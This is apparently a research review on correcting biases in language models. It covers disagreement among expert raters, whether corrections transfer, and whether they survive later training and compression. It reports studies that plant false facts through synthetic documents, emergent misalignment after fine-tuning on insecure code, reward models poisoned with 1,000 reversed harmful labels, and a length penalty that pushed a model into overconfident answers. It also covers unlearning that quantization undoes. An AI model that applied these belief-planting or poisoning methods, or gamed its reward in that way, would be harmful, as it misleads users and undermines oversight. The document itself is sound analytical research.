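Suppose three psychiatrists compare answers A and B, and two prefer A. A reward model that fits these votes exactly gives A a two-thirds chance of winning:

σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 2/3, so r(A) − r(B) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

When two of three psychiatrists choose A, the reward model learns the same gap as it would if all three slightly preferred A and each would choose it two times out of three. The third psychiatrist may think A is dangerous, but the votes don't record how strongly anyone objects, so the model treats a serious conflict as a mild shared preference.

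Further training can then turn that mild preference into near certainty. Under the formula for the best model, a gap of ln 2 multiplies the odds of giving A instead of B by 2^(1/β). The table shows the result for a model that originally gave both answers equally often.

| β | Odds of A to B after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1,024 to 1 |

Savage and colleagues tried β values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. In practice, training usually stops before the model reaches these odds, and the model also learns from similar questions where the vote may have gone the other way. Still, with a low β, a two-to-one vote leads the model to favor the majority's answer almost completely.

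Averaging numerical ratings causes a different problem. If A rates an answer 4 for its treatment of AI limits and C rates it 2, the average is 3, a score neither psychiatrist thinks the answer deserves. A model trained towards that score may satisfy neither standard.

### Better rubrics

One response to disagreement is to ask experts more precise questions. *ClinAlign* (2026) collected 7,034 medical comparisons, took the majority vote of three physicians on each, and had physicians validate detailed scoring criteria. Elhassan and colleagues reversed a clinician's preference before ranking the models if the clinician had scored the other answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy.

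Detailed criteria can at least show what experts disagree about. Experts A and C would probably agree on whether an answer says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. A scoring guide could record these separately instead of combining them into one mark for "boundaries". The psychiatrists would then disagree only about how much each should count.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would settle that remaining question. Their psychiatrists already had detailed descriptions of every score, and longer training might only teach them to conform. The concern is reasonable, but one 90-minute session is too little to show what better criteria could achieve. Jafari and colleagues suggest measuring agreement separately for each scale and averaging scores only where agreement is adequate. They would also treat strong disagreement as a reason for the system to be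 more cautious or refer the case to a person.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Some disagreement comes from people who have no settled opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two existing collections of ratings for people who contradicted themselves. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another rated one version of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness and another version 0. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

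Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6 per cent of cases. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency did not cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that removing these raters produces a better reward model.

Consistency is also a poor test of expertise. Someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, and Expert C's repeated scores of 2 would probably pass too. Repeating some questions would be an easy way to detect carelessness among psychiatrists, but it would not resolve a stable difference in clinical philosophy.

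### Keeping the different views

Another approach is to keep the individual judgements. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings of model answers from 1,095 members of the public in the United States and Germany. The raters disagreed on about 85 per cent of the answers. The researchers then used DPO to train seven models to be less toxic, handling the disagreement in five ways.

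| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater per answer | 0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked 53 per cent better than taking a majority vote, which Ali and colleagues take as evidence that disagreement contains useful information. But averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, and the small difference could be due to chance. The advantage over majority voting may come from preserving how strongly people felt, which an average also does to some extent. Using only unanimous ratings worked poorly, but that result is hard to interpret because the method discarded most of the data.

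The experiment also measured only how much toxicity fell, not whether the trained models could represent the different views. Each training run still produced a single model with one set of behaviour. Keeping the psychiatrists' views separate would mean training one reward model on ratings from safety-first clinicians, another on ratings from those who prioritise engagement, and so on. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical philosophy before they start rating, so that developers can label the data accordingly. A crisis line could then give more weight to the approach that suits its users. The developer of a general chatbot would still have to decide whose judgement applies, which is harder because the chatbot often can't tell whether someone is in danger or just curious.

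Three psychiatrists are too few to justify a separate reward model for each school. A reward model trained only on Expert A's ratings would imitate Expert A, including any personal quirks, so we couldn't assume it represented safety-first psychiatry. A better study would recruit perhaps ten psychiatrists from each school and have them compare pairs of answers, with some pairs repeated weeks later. If psychiatrists agreed much more with their own school than with the others, and nearly always with their own earlier choices, separate reward models would be worth building.

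## Do corrections reach unseen questions, and do they spill into other subjects?

Nobody can train a model on every question it will be asked, so a correction has to carry over to new questions, ideally without affecting subjects where the model was already right. Near transfer looks achievable. The correction by Gao and colleagues held on new number series and on share returns from a later period, and the biology training shifted scores in all four engineering fields. Most evidence on far transfer comes from studies of topics other than bias, such as planted facts, puzzles and harmful advice.

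### The same task at another hospital

Much of what a model learns in one setting may not carry over to another, even when the change is modest. Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, trained four small medical models to mark the problems, tests and treatments mentioned in doctors' notes. They trained one copy of each model on American notes and another on notes from a cancer hospital network in Pakistan, where clinicians had labelled 200 notes for the study. They tested both copies on unseen notes from both countries. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

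| Model | US training, US notes | US training, Pakistani notes | Pakistani training, Pakistani notes | Pakistani training, US notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| BioMegatron | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| BioBERT | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

Local training raised scores on local notes by 0.12 to 0.20, but the locally trained models did badly on American notes. The pattern was the same when the models extracted medication details or answered questions about a patient.

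Hasheminasab and colleagues suspect bias in the American training data, but the scores can't establish that because they don't show the direction of the errors. Scores also fell both when models trained on American data were tested on Pakistani data and when the countries were reversed, which might partly reflect different labelling habits. If American labellers mark "severe chest pain" as the problem and Pakistani labellers mark only "chest pain", a model trained on one country's data will lose points on the other's without misunderstanding anything.

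The low American scores show only that 120 Pakistani training notes were not enough to teach the task in general. They don't show that local training destroyed an existing skill, because those copies had never had the American training. No copy was trained on both sets, though that was the obvious remedy to try. The largest of the four models has 354 million weights, so a modern model might do better. Still, someone who corrects a model's triage decisions using one clinic's messages should test it on another clinic's messages before assuming it works there.

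### How far a planted fact travels

Slocum and colleagues tested questions much further from the training material. They used document training to plant 24 false facts, one at a time, in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. For comparison, they also tried asserting each fact in a persuasive prompt and editing the weights directly to replace one association with another.

Their tests of generality asked about the consequences of a fact, never about the fact itself. A model that treats 450°F as the normal temperature for baking cakes should also give different advice on safety in commercial kitchens and estimate a different maintenance budget for a bakery, because hotter ovens wear differently. Document training and prompting both produced such changes for most facts, while direct editing mostly failed. A model trained on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead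 of the square, even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

Prompting did much worse when the researchers challenged the models. They told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a passage that assumed the fact, and had a second model argue with it over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact. Models trained on documents usually kept it, and some tried to persuade their opponent. Making a model reason longer before answering had almost no effect.

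These results depended on how plausible the planted fact was. The most plausible facts concerned recent events, such as Indonesia withdrawing an application to join a group of countries. Others were plausible-sounding but false technical claims, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible contradicted basic science. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Testing only the physics problems would have suggested that the planting had worked completely.

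The researchers also tested the models with probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. An ordinary probe classed most planted facts as true and the real facts they replaced as false. A stricter probe, trained on planted truths as well as planted falsehoods in a smaller model, still detected most of the falsehoods. The only ones it missed were among the most plausible: all of those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues note that a probe that separates planted facts from real ones may be detecting the odd style of the training documents rather than disbelief.

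Most bias corrections are plausible. For instance, the claim that share returns tend to reverse slightly contradicts nothing basic. But success depends on how plausible the new claim is to the original model, not on whether it is true. On most tests, the probability that the original model gave to a false answer explained roughly 60 per cent of the variation in how well the planting worked. A plausible but mistaken correction could therefore take hold more firmly than a surprising but accurate one, and asking the model to reconsider would probably not reveal the mistake.

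Variety in the documents matters too. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much worse on indirect ones. Planted facts usually began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, which is no more than the smallest training run on biology papers used.

A bias, however, is usually a tendency rather than a fact. A model trained on documents saying that forecasters give too much weight to recent values might repeat this accurately and still over-extrapolate. Slocum and colleagues studied only isolated facts and say that planting connected systems of belief, or values, has yet to be tested.

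### Does supervised fine-tuning only memorise?

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own answers, which can be scored by a reward model or, where the right answer is known, by a simple check. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argued in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that RL teaches a model rules it can apply elsewhere, while SFT mostly leads it to memorize the training examples.

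One test was a card game in which the model has to make 24 from four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but the test prompt told the model to count them as 11, 12 and 13. Reinforcement learning (RL) raised the success rate under the new rule from 11.5 to 15.0 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered it to 3.4 per cent. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Its accuracy per step rose from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent with RL and fell to 1.3 per cent with SFT. In both tasks, the drop caused by SFT accounted for most of the difference between the two methods.

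Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found that this damage occurred because the instructions never changed during training, so the models learned to ignore them. They trained models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, using the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". They then told the models to answer with numbers but still accepted only the old words. The models did almost as well as before, which showed that they could still solve the puzzle but had stopped following the instructions.

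Replacing the commands with different random words in each training example largely solved the problem. Adding worked reasoning to the answers helped with harder puzzles, and the two changes together matched or beat RL on these games. Correcting a bias with thousands of identically worded questions could cause the same problem. The number-series experiment by Gao and colleagues used the same prompt throughout, so their model may have this weakness.

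Other replies attribute poor transfer to the length of training or the amount of data. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, performance outside mathematics had improved little and had fallen in some areas. After eight passes, a 14-billion-weight model's score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1 to 63.3 per cent. Scores on several tests dipped before they rose, so results from a shorter experiment would have suggested that SFT doesn't transfer. Weaker models gained much less, and training on low-quality solutions reduced the 14-billion-weight model's programming score from 37.5 to 20.4 per cent.

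Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that the usual comparison is unfair because RL trains on several answers to each question and SFT on only one. When they gave SFT as many answers as RL, about 138,000 in all, it matched RL on reasoning tasks outside mathematics, and with the best mixture of answers it did better. But 90 per cent of that mixture came from a model already trained with RL, so the result doesn't show that RL is unnecessary.

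Whether RL generalizes better than SFT is still disputed. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found RL consistently better than SFT for translating legal texts. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL has an advantage and tries to reduce it by filtering the SFT examples. But none of the studies in this dispute measured bias.

 

Chu et al. and Lin et al. tested games and navigation, while Ren et al. and Hou et al. tested mathematics and general reasoning. All four measured success or accuracy, not the direction of the errors.

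### From one bias to another

In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on an actual bias, the tendency to follow claims such as "90% of people choose X". In their training questions, the claim supported the right answer half the time and a wrong answer half the time, so following it brought no advantage. The RL score also penalised the model for following a wrong claim. They then tested the models with cues absent from training, including appeals to authority and irrelevant information.

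The table shows results for a model with 4 billion weights on 246 questions from the subjects used in training. The gap is accuracy when the cue favours the right answer minus accuracy when it favours the wrong one, so a model unaffected by the cue would have a gap of zero.

| Cue | Accuracy with misleading cue (%): original | SFT | RL | Gap (points): original | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
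| Majority claim (trained) | 63.3 | 72.4 | 68.7 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 9.6 |
| Authority claim (new) | 60.5 | 60.2 | 74.0 | 9.0 | 21.1 | 15.4 |
| Irrelevant information (new) | 45.9 | 75.2 | 73.9 | 32.9 | −3.7 | 7.8 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that RL carries over to new cues and SFT doesn't. The accuracy figures support this for appeals to authority, but both methods carried over to irrelevant information. RL barely changed the gap for majority claims, and neither method reduced the gap for authority. Much of the gain from RL seems to be general improvement, since accuracy without any cue also rose, from 66.2 to 80.8 per cent. With so few questions, each gap is uncertain by several points, but there is little sign that either method taught the model to ignore cues in general.

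Studies of social stereotypes have also found some transfer. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that DPO training on gender stereotypes alone worked about as well as DPO training on every type of stereotype, whereas SFT needed all the types. But the overall effects were small. On one set of questions, DPO improved four of six models and made the other two worse, while SFT improved none appreciably and made three worse. Asking the models to reason step by step worked much better than either method.

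The scoring also rewards overcorrection. One question describes an office shared by a jogger and a wheelchair user, then asks which of them is productive. The description gives no reason to choose either, but Xu and colleagues count "the wheelchair user" as an unbiased answer. A model that always chose the wheelchair user would get a perfect score, and one that chose at random would get about 50 per cent, close to most of the models' starting scores.

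In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) trained models to apply psychologists' techniques for reducing prejudice, such as imagining a person who contradicts a stereotype. Examples about gender reduced bias on other dimensions by up to 14.8 per cent. But in their main experiment, training alone had a modest and inconsistent effect, and most of the improvement came from having the model revise its answers. *FairReason* (2025) compared three training methods against social bias and found RL the most effective. None of these studies tested a bias in a specialist field such as finance or engineering.

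### How narrow training changes a model broadly

Training can also change answers that nobody meant to change. Slocum and colleagues planted a false claim about a drug for a nerve disease in a model, which then mentioned the drug when a user wanted help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. The added web pages and document markers made such mentions much rarer but didn't eliminate them.

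Someone who checks a corrected model only with standard tests could miss some side effects. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found that models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones, while their scores on standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic hardly changed. The documents were fictional, so accurate ones might not do the same harm.

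Opinions can spread in a similar way. In 2024, Kai Chen and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on a small number of politically slanted answers about one topic also shifted its answers on unrelated topics. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

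A correction may spread to other subjects because the training examples don't rule it out. Suppose every example rewards bad medical advice. A model could fit them by giving bad advice only about medicine or about everything. No example covers another subject, so the loss is the same for both, and the model tends to end up with whichever change is easier to make. Later work summarised in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) suggests that the broad change is easier because it fits the examples better for a given amount of change to the weights. Researchers have produced this spread with a rank-one LoRA correction, so limiting the size of a correction doesn't necessarily limit its reach.

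### A thousand bad comparisons

Puri and Prakash looked for the same effect in reward models. They trained each of two strong reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from one field, either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer labelled as better. As a control, they trained on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was labelled as better. A different language model wrote the test questions, to reduce the chance that the reward models were responding to writing style.

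The table shows how often one of the reward models, built on Llama, preferred the harmful answer.

| Field | Original (%) | Politeness training (%) | Bad medical pairs (%) | Bad financial pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careers | 0 | 9 | 86 | 98 |
| Finance | 0 | 3 | 83 | 100 |
| Home safety | 0 | 11 | 100 | 100 |
| Law | 0 | 13 | 97 | 100 |
| Medicine | 0 | 22 | 99 | 97 |
| Relationships | 0 | 2 | 55 | 90 |
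| Sport | 0 | 10 | 95 | 98 |
| Computer security | 0 | 6 | 86 | 98 |

The effect was weaker on questions further from the training pairs. On open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the reward model preferred the harmful answer in 17 per cent of pairs after the medical training and 37 per cent after the financial training. The harm would have been hard to detect with a standard test for reward models, because the overall score fell by only about 5 points, from 83.8, and stayed above the other reward model's score before any bad training.

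Puri and Prakash treat politeness training as a benign control, but its results deserve more attention than they give them. Before this training, the reward model never preferred a harmful answer. Afterwards it did so in 9.5 per cent of all pairs and 22 per cent of medical ones, even though every answer in the training data was sound. Most of its preferences were still correct, but the average lead of sound answers over harmful ones fell from about 37 points to 3. Narrow training seems to have weakened the model's distinction between good and bad advice even where it didn't reverse it.

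Language models trained on the same pairs moved less. A language model counted as preferring whichever answer it gave the higher average probability per token. The Llama language model preferred the harmful answer in 25 per cent of pairs before training, 54 to 56 per cent after SFT and 67 to 71 per cent after DPO. The equivalent Qwen model reached only about 30 per cent with DPO. The comparison is inexact because the probability of a text also depends on its wording, and the original language models already "preferred" harm in about a quarter of cases. The models' written answers changed even less. After SFT, between 1.2 and 8 per cent of their answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, and after DPO none of 800 were.

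The labels in this experiment were deliberately reversed, which made them much worse than anything a careful expert would produce. Nobody has yet shown that a milder fault, such as financial analysts' habit of preferring optimistic reports, spreads from one field to another in the same way. But the experiment shows that even a small dataset can cause this spread, since it used only 1,000 comparisons, which is few by the standards of this work.

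### Why wide reach is also a risk

A correction is meant to reach new questions, and occasionally it also has a welcome effect on other subjects, as when training on animal welfare raised a model's concern for humans. But any faults in the correction spread by the same process, to questions the corrector is least likely to check.

A correction that is right in one field can be wrong in another. A model that forecasts share returns should give recent values very little weight, but early in an epidemic, new cases may grow by 10 per cent a day for weeks. If there are 1,000 new cases today, the best forecast for a week from now is about 1,950, while a model that had learned to discount trends in general might forecast 1,200. Unlike training on share returns alone, training on Gao and colleagues' number series with different values of ρ partly guards against this error, because it rewards a model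 for estimating how persistent each series is.

Removing one fault can also encourage another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for long answers:

new score = original score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With the length penalty λ set to 4 or 8, the answers became shorter, as intended. They also sounded more confident, and the model got fewer open-ended factual questions right, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. With λ at zero, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty was responsible. The model could no longer raise its training score by writing more, but it could still raise it by sounding confident.

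Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting these faults and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out such a substitution. They also proved that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can never rule one out, however good the set. The problem appears only in the answers a language model writes after training on the corrected model's scores, so the test needs to use those answers.

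Spillover can be limited to some extent. According to work summarised by Puri and Prakash, a penalty for departing from the original model can keep a harmful lesson narrow. The penalty might also stop a good correction from reaching the new questions it was meant for, but no experiment described here has measured that trade-off for a domain-specific bias. Adding training examples from neighbouring fields is a more direct remedy, because the model can learn from them where the correction should stop. Someone correcting forecasts of share returns could include questions about epidemics and river levels, with the right forecast for each.

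Tests should include subjects other than the one used in training. Ren and colleagues trained only on mathematics, yet their models became more willing to answer harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes". They found this because they had included a safety test unrelated to mathematics.

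## Do corrections survive later training and deployment?

After correcting a model, a developer often trains it again, perhaps to follow instructions better or write code, and then compresses it to run on cheaper hardware. Either step can weaken or undo the correction. The evidence on later training comes mainly from two experiments that taught a model concern for animals. The clearest evidence on compression comes from a model that an American company retrained to discuss topics censored in China. None of this work concerns a field like finance or medicine, but it used the same kinds of training that are used to correct models in those fields.

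### Documents about animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh wanted a model to consider animals' interests without being asked. They took two copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a finished chat model with 8 billion weights, and trained one on about 2,500 documents, such as policy memos and research abstracts, that another language model had written from a template. The documents reported, with invented statistics, that organisations got better results when they considered animal welfare, and that helpful and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for animals. The documents contained no instructions to care about animals. The researchers trained the other copy on a similar number of questions about animals, paired with compassionate answers.

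The test had 26 questions, including one about how a city could relocate a colony of foxes. A language model marked each answer pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria were relevant, such as whether the answer considered harm to the foxes and offered gentler options. Brazilek and Tidmarsh had not yet checked these marks against human experts. They tested both copies, trained them further on ordinary questions and answers unrelated to animals, and tested them again.

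| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents (%) | Trained on questions and answers (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 40.4 | 36.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 | 0.5 |

The document copy had learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the initial gap of 36 points doesn't show that documents are the better format. In engineering, Northen and Wang found the opposite. Answer length may also have affected the scores. The training answers averaged 74 tokens, and a model that has learned to answer so briefly has little room to satisfy several criteria.

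Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that the documents' advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples (last row of the table). The gap closed because the other copy gained 10 points, although its new examples weren't about animals. The document copy lost 29 points during the first 2,500 unrelated examples but none during the next 2,500, so the closed gap doesn't show that the training had worn off. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the other copy's gain came from differences in structure between the two sets of questions and answers.

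A separate comparison suggests that some of the effect lasted. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one model on animal documents and another on documents about urban density, made in the same way, then trained both on 5,000 unrelated examples. The animal model then scored 55.7 per cent and the urban-density model 44.8. Both copies in the table also finished above 44.8, so each format may have had a lasting effect, but this comparison is rough because the results come from separate experiments.

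The animal model also showed more concern for humans than the urban-density model, although its documents never discussed human welfare. This difference remained after unrelated training. But only five questions measured concern for humans, and both models' answers often turned into gibberish, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Does the subject of later training matter?

Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, tested whether some kinds of later training do more damage than others. Using the same settings, they fine-tuned two copies of a Llama model already trained on 3,000 animal documents. One copy was trained on 5,000 general requests, such as brainstorming and summarising, and the other on 5,000 programming tasks. On 30 English questions from a newer version of the animal test, the score fell from 60.2 to 35.7 per cent after training on the general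 requests. After training on the programming tasks, it was 65.2 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from the starting score.

One question came from an Australian farmer with several hundred wild horses on his land. The helpfulness model recommended culling and fencing and gave a price per head. The coding model also called culling the most effective immediate option, but it discussed how hard it is to kill the horses humanely and suggested fertility control and relocation.

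Seawell and colleagues propose that later training does most damage when it overlaps with what the model learned earlier. For small changes to the weights, the idea can be written as

change in score ≈ g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ

Here d₁ is how far the later training moves the first weight, and g₁ is how much the animal score rises per unit increase in that weight. If training on coding mostly moves weights that have little effect on answers about animals, the sum will be close to zero. Training on general conversation probably moves more of the weights that affect those answers, so the sum could be large, but it could be either positive or negative. This overlap can explain why the score changed a lot, but not why it fell. Explaining the fall also requires assuming that the helpfulness examples discouraged comments on animal welfare, for instance because their answers rarely mentioned it unless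 asked. Seawell and colleagues did not measure the overlap.

All the later training was in English, but the models were evaluated in other languages on two tests. The second covers moral reasoning more generally, with questions such as how to be patient with a grandmother who has dementia.

| | Animals: English (%) | Animals: other languages (%) | General: English (%) | General: English, Malay and Hindi (%) |
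|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before later training | 60.2 | 38.6 | 58.0 | – |
| After helpfulness training | 35.7 | 22.9 | 46.4 | 52.3 |
| After coding training | 65.2 | 48.6 | 71.9 | 51.2 |

The animal results fit the overlap explanation. The coding model kept its large lead in languages other than English, so the difference can't come only from English phrases that one model had learned to use or avoid.

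On general moral reasoning, the coding model scored 25.5 points higher than the helpfulness model in English, but this lead disappeared when the test included Malay and Hindi. Seawell and colleagues infer that the model's concern for animals is encoded more deeply than its general moral reasoning. They attribute the lost lead mainly to Hindi, where the coding model scored 5.3 points lower, partly because it answered in Hindi more often and both models write Hindi badly.

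The figures don't support this account. The coding model was 0.8 points behind in Malay, so if it had kept a 25.5-point lead in English, it would have been ahead by an average of (25.5 − 5.3 − 0.8) / 3 = 6.5 points. It was actually 1.1 points behind on average, because its lead on the English questions was only 2.8 points in the multilingual run. The lead had therefore nearly vanished in English too. Until someone explains why two runs on the same 67 English questions gave such different results, the general test is weak evidence of how deeply anything is encoded.

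The helpfulness training may also have damaged the model more generally. Two of 20 sampled answers were partly incoherent. On control questions, which check that a model doesn't extend moral concern to things that plainly can't feel, the helpfulness model scored 22 per cent, compared with 56 before the training and 78 for the coding model. A generally damaged model would do worse on animal questions in every language, as this one did. Repeating the helpfulness and coding training on a Llama model that had never seen the animal documents would help tell these explanations apart. If the helpfulness copy still scored 30 points lower than the coding copy, the gap would have little to do with losing a learned concern for animals.

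Even the helpfulness model may have kept part of what it learned. In the earlier study, a Llama model trained without animal documents scored 17 to 20 per cent after 5,000 general examples, well below the helpfulness model's 35.7 per cent. The tests and examples differed, so this comparison is also rough.

When Seawell and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of SFT, even training on code lowered the score, to 30.3 per cent, while training for helpfulness lowered it to 15.4 per cent. The two runs used different reward models, which may explain part of the difference. Reinforcement learning did not greatly reduce the animal score in the earlier study, so its effect is unsettled.

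These experiments used one small model, and neither involved a correction with a checkable answer. The overlap idea could be tested on a forecasting model like that of Gao and colleagues by training it further on either investment chat or code and comparing how much over-extrapolation each brings back. Seawell and colleagues suggest that mixing some of the original correction examples into the later training might protect the correction, but they did not try it.

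### R1 1776 and its compressed version

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On topics censored in China, it often skipped the reasoning and either refused to answer or repeated the government's position. Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained the model and published the result in February 2025 as R1 1776. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 user prompts on them in several languages, along with factual answers. Some of these topics have a reference standard, such as what happened on Tiananmen Square in 1989, but others don't, such as what Taiwan's status ought to be.

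Perplexity says on the download page for its *R1 1776* model that it tested the model on more than 1,000 examples, with human and model judges checking for evasive or sanitised answers. It also reports that the model's mathematics and reasoning were as good as before.

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched for refusals without a fixed list of questions. They started the model's reply with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes" and let the model continue. For each topic that came up, they had the model write six requests and then try to answer them. If it refused at least half the time, they counted the topic as refused and used it to prompt further lists.

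They ran this search on a version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights, while the main model has 671 billion. At full precision, with each weight stored in 16 bits, the smaller model refused none of these politically sensitive topics. When compressed to 8 bits, it refused ten clusters of them, including human rights, the Chinese political system and the Covid-19 pandemic. Asked to explain Tiananmen Square, the compressed model skipped its reasoning and refused, while the full-precision model described the protests.

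Rager and colleagues saw similar refusals from the model on Perplexity's service for software developers. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service was running a compressed version of the model, although the company had tested the full-precision version during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

Compression may also explain an earlier complaint. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (March 2025) reported that Perplexity's free version of R1 1776 gave more nuanced answers in English but largely unchanged ones in Chinese, where it still wrote that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. China Media Project blamed inadequate retraining. If that is right, the correction failed to transfer between languages. But if the free version was also compressed, the retraining may have worked and compression may have undone it. Giving the full-precision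 model the same Chinese questions would have shown which explanation was right.

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) later tested R1 1776 through Perplexity's service on 10,030 English prompts, all of which the original model had censored, and found no refusals. The test may have taken place after the fix.

However, a model that answers more prompts does not necessarily answer them accurately. Naseh and colleagues also got the original model to answer most of the prompts by writing the start of its reasoning. They then had two other models compare 600 pairs of answers for accuracy. One preferred the original model's answer in 58 per cent of cases and the other in 62.5 per cent. In one example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. The two judging models could also have made mistakes, but a test that counts only refusals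 would miss this kind of error.

### How compression can lose a correction

Compression, or quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest of a small number of values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the usual formula for a group of weights stored in N bits:

step = largest absolute weight / 2^(N−1)

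compressed weight = step × round(weight / step)

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. Real weights are far smaller, but the arithmetic is the same. Compressing to 4 bits rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 25, while compressing to 8 bits rounds it to the nearest multiple of about 1.56. If a correction moves one weight from 30 to 33, 4-bit compression rounds both values to 25 and the change disappears. With 8 bits they become 29.7 and 32.8, so the change survives.

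Zhang and colleagues studied models trained to forget particular news articles and books. When the training method was designed to preserve the models' other abilities, the models retained an average of 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent after 4-bit compression. Compression to 8 bits made little difference. According to the researchers, the training changes the weights so little that most of them round to the same 4-bit value as before.

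That explanation is incomplete, because small changes to many weights should largely survive rounding. Suppose the rounding step is 25 and training raises every weight by 0.5. About one weight in 50 will cross a rounding boundary and jump by 25, so the average increase is still 0.5. Individual weights now have large errors, but over millions of weights the errors mostly cancel.

Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, trace much of the loss to earlier rounding, during the corrective training itself. Much of the software for removing knowledge stores the weights in a 16-bit format whose values are further apart for larger numbers. Near 0.01, neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart. If a training step tries to add 0.00001 to a weight of 0.01, the result rounds back to 0.01, and the same happens at every later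 step of that size. The same step can change a weight of 0.001, because the values there are only about 0.000008 apart.

In two widely used sets of training code, 83 to 95 per cent of the weights never changed. The correction ended up almost entirely in weights close to zero, which some 4-bit formats round to zero or nearly zero even after training has moved them. The changes were therefore no longer spread out enough for the rounding errors to cancel.

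Yuan and Yuan tested this by changing how the software rounded weights during training. Instead of always rounding to the nearest value, it rounded up or down at random, with probabilities that kept the average correct. 4-bit compression raised a score for reproducing the forgotten articles by 24.9 points with ordinary rounding, but by only 2.1 points with random rounding. A developer can therefore guard against this kind of loss by checking what share of the weights moved during the correction.

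None of this neatly explains why R1 1776's correction failed when the model was quantized to 8 bits. The correction may have depended on a single early choice between reasoning and skipping straight to a refusal. Naseh and colleagues found that the original DeepSeek-R1 usually gave a full answer once they had started its reasoning for it. If retraining made the model only slightly more likely to reason than to refuse, a small rounding error could have reversed that choice and changed the whole answer. Nobody has tested this, but a simple first step would be to measure the probability of each opening in the 8-bit and unquantized versions.

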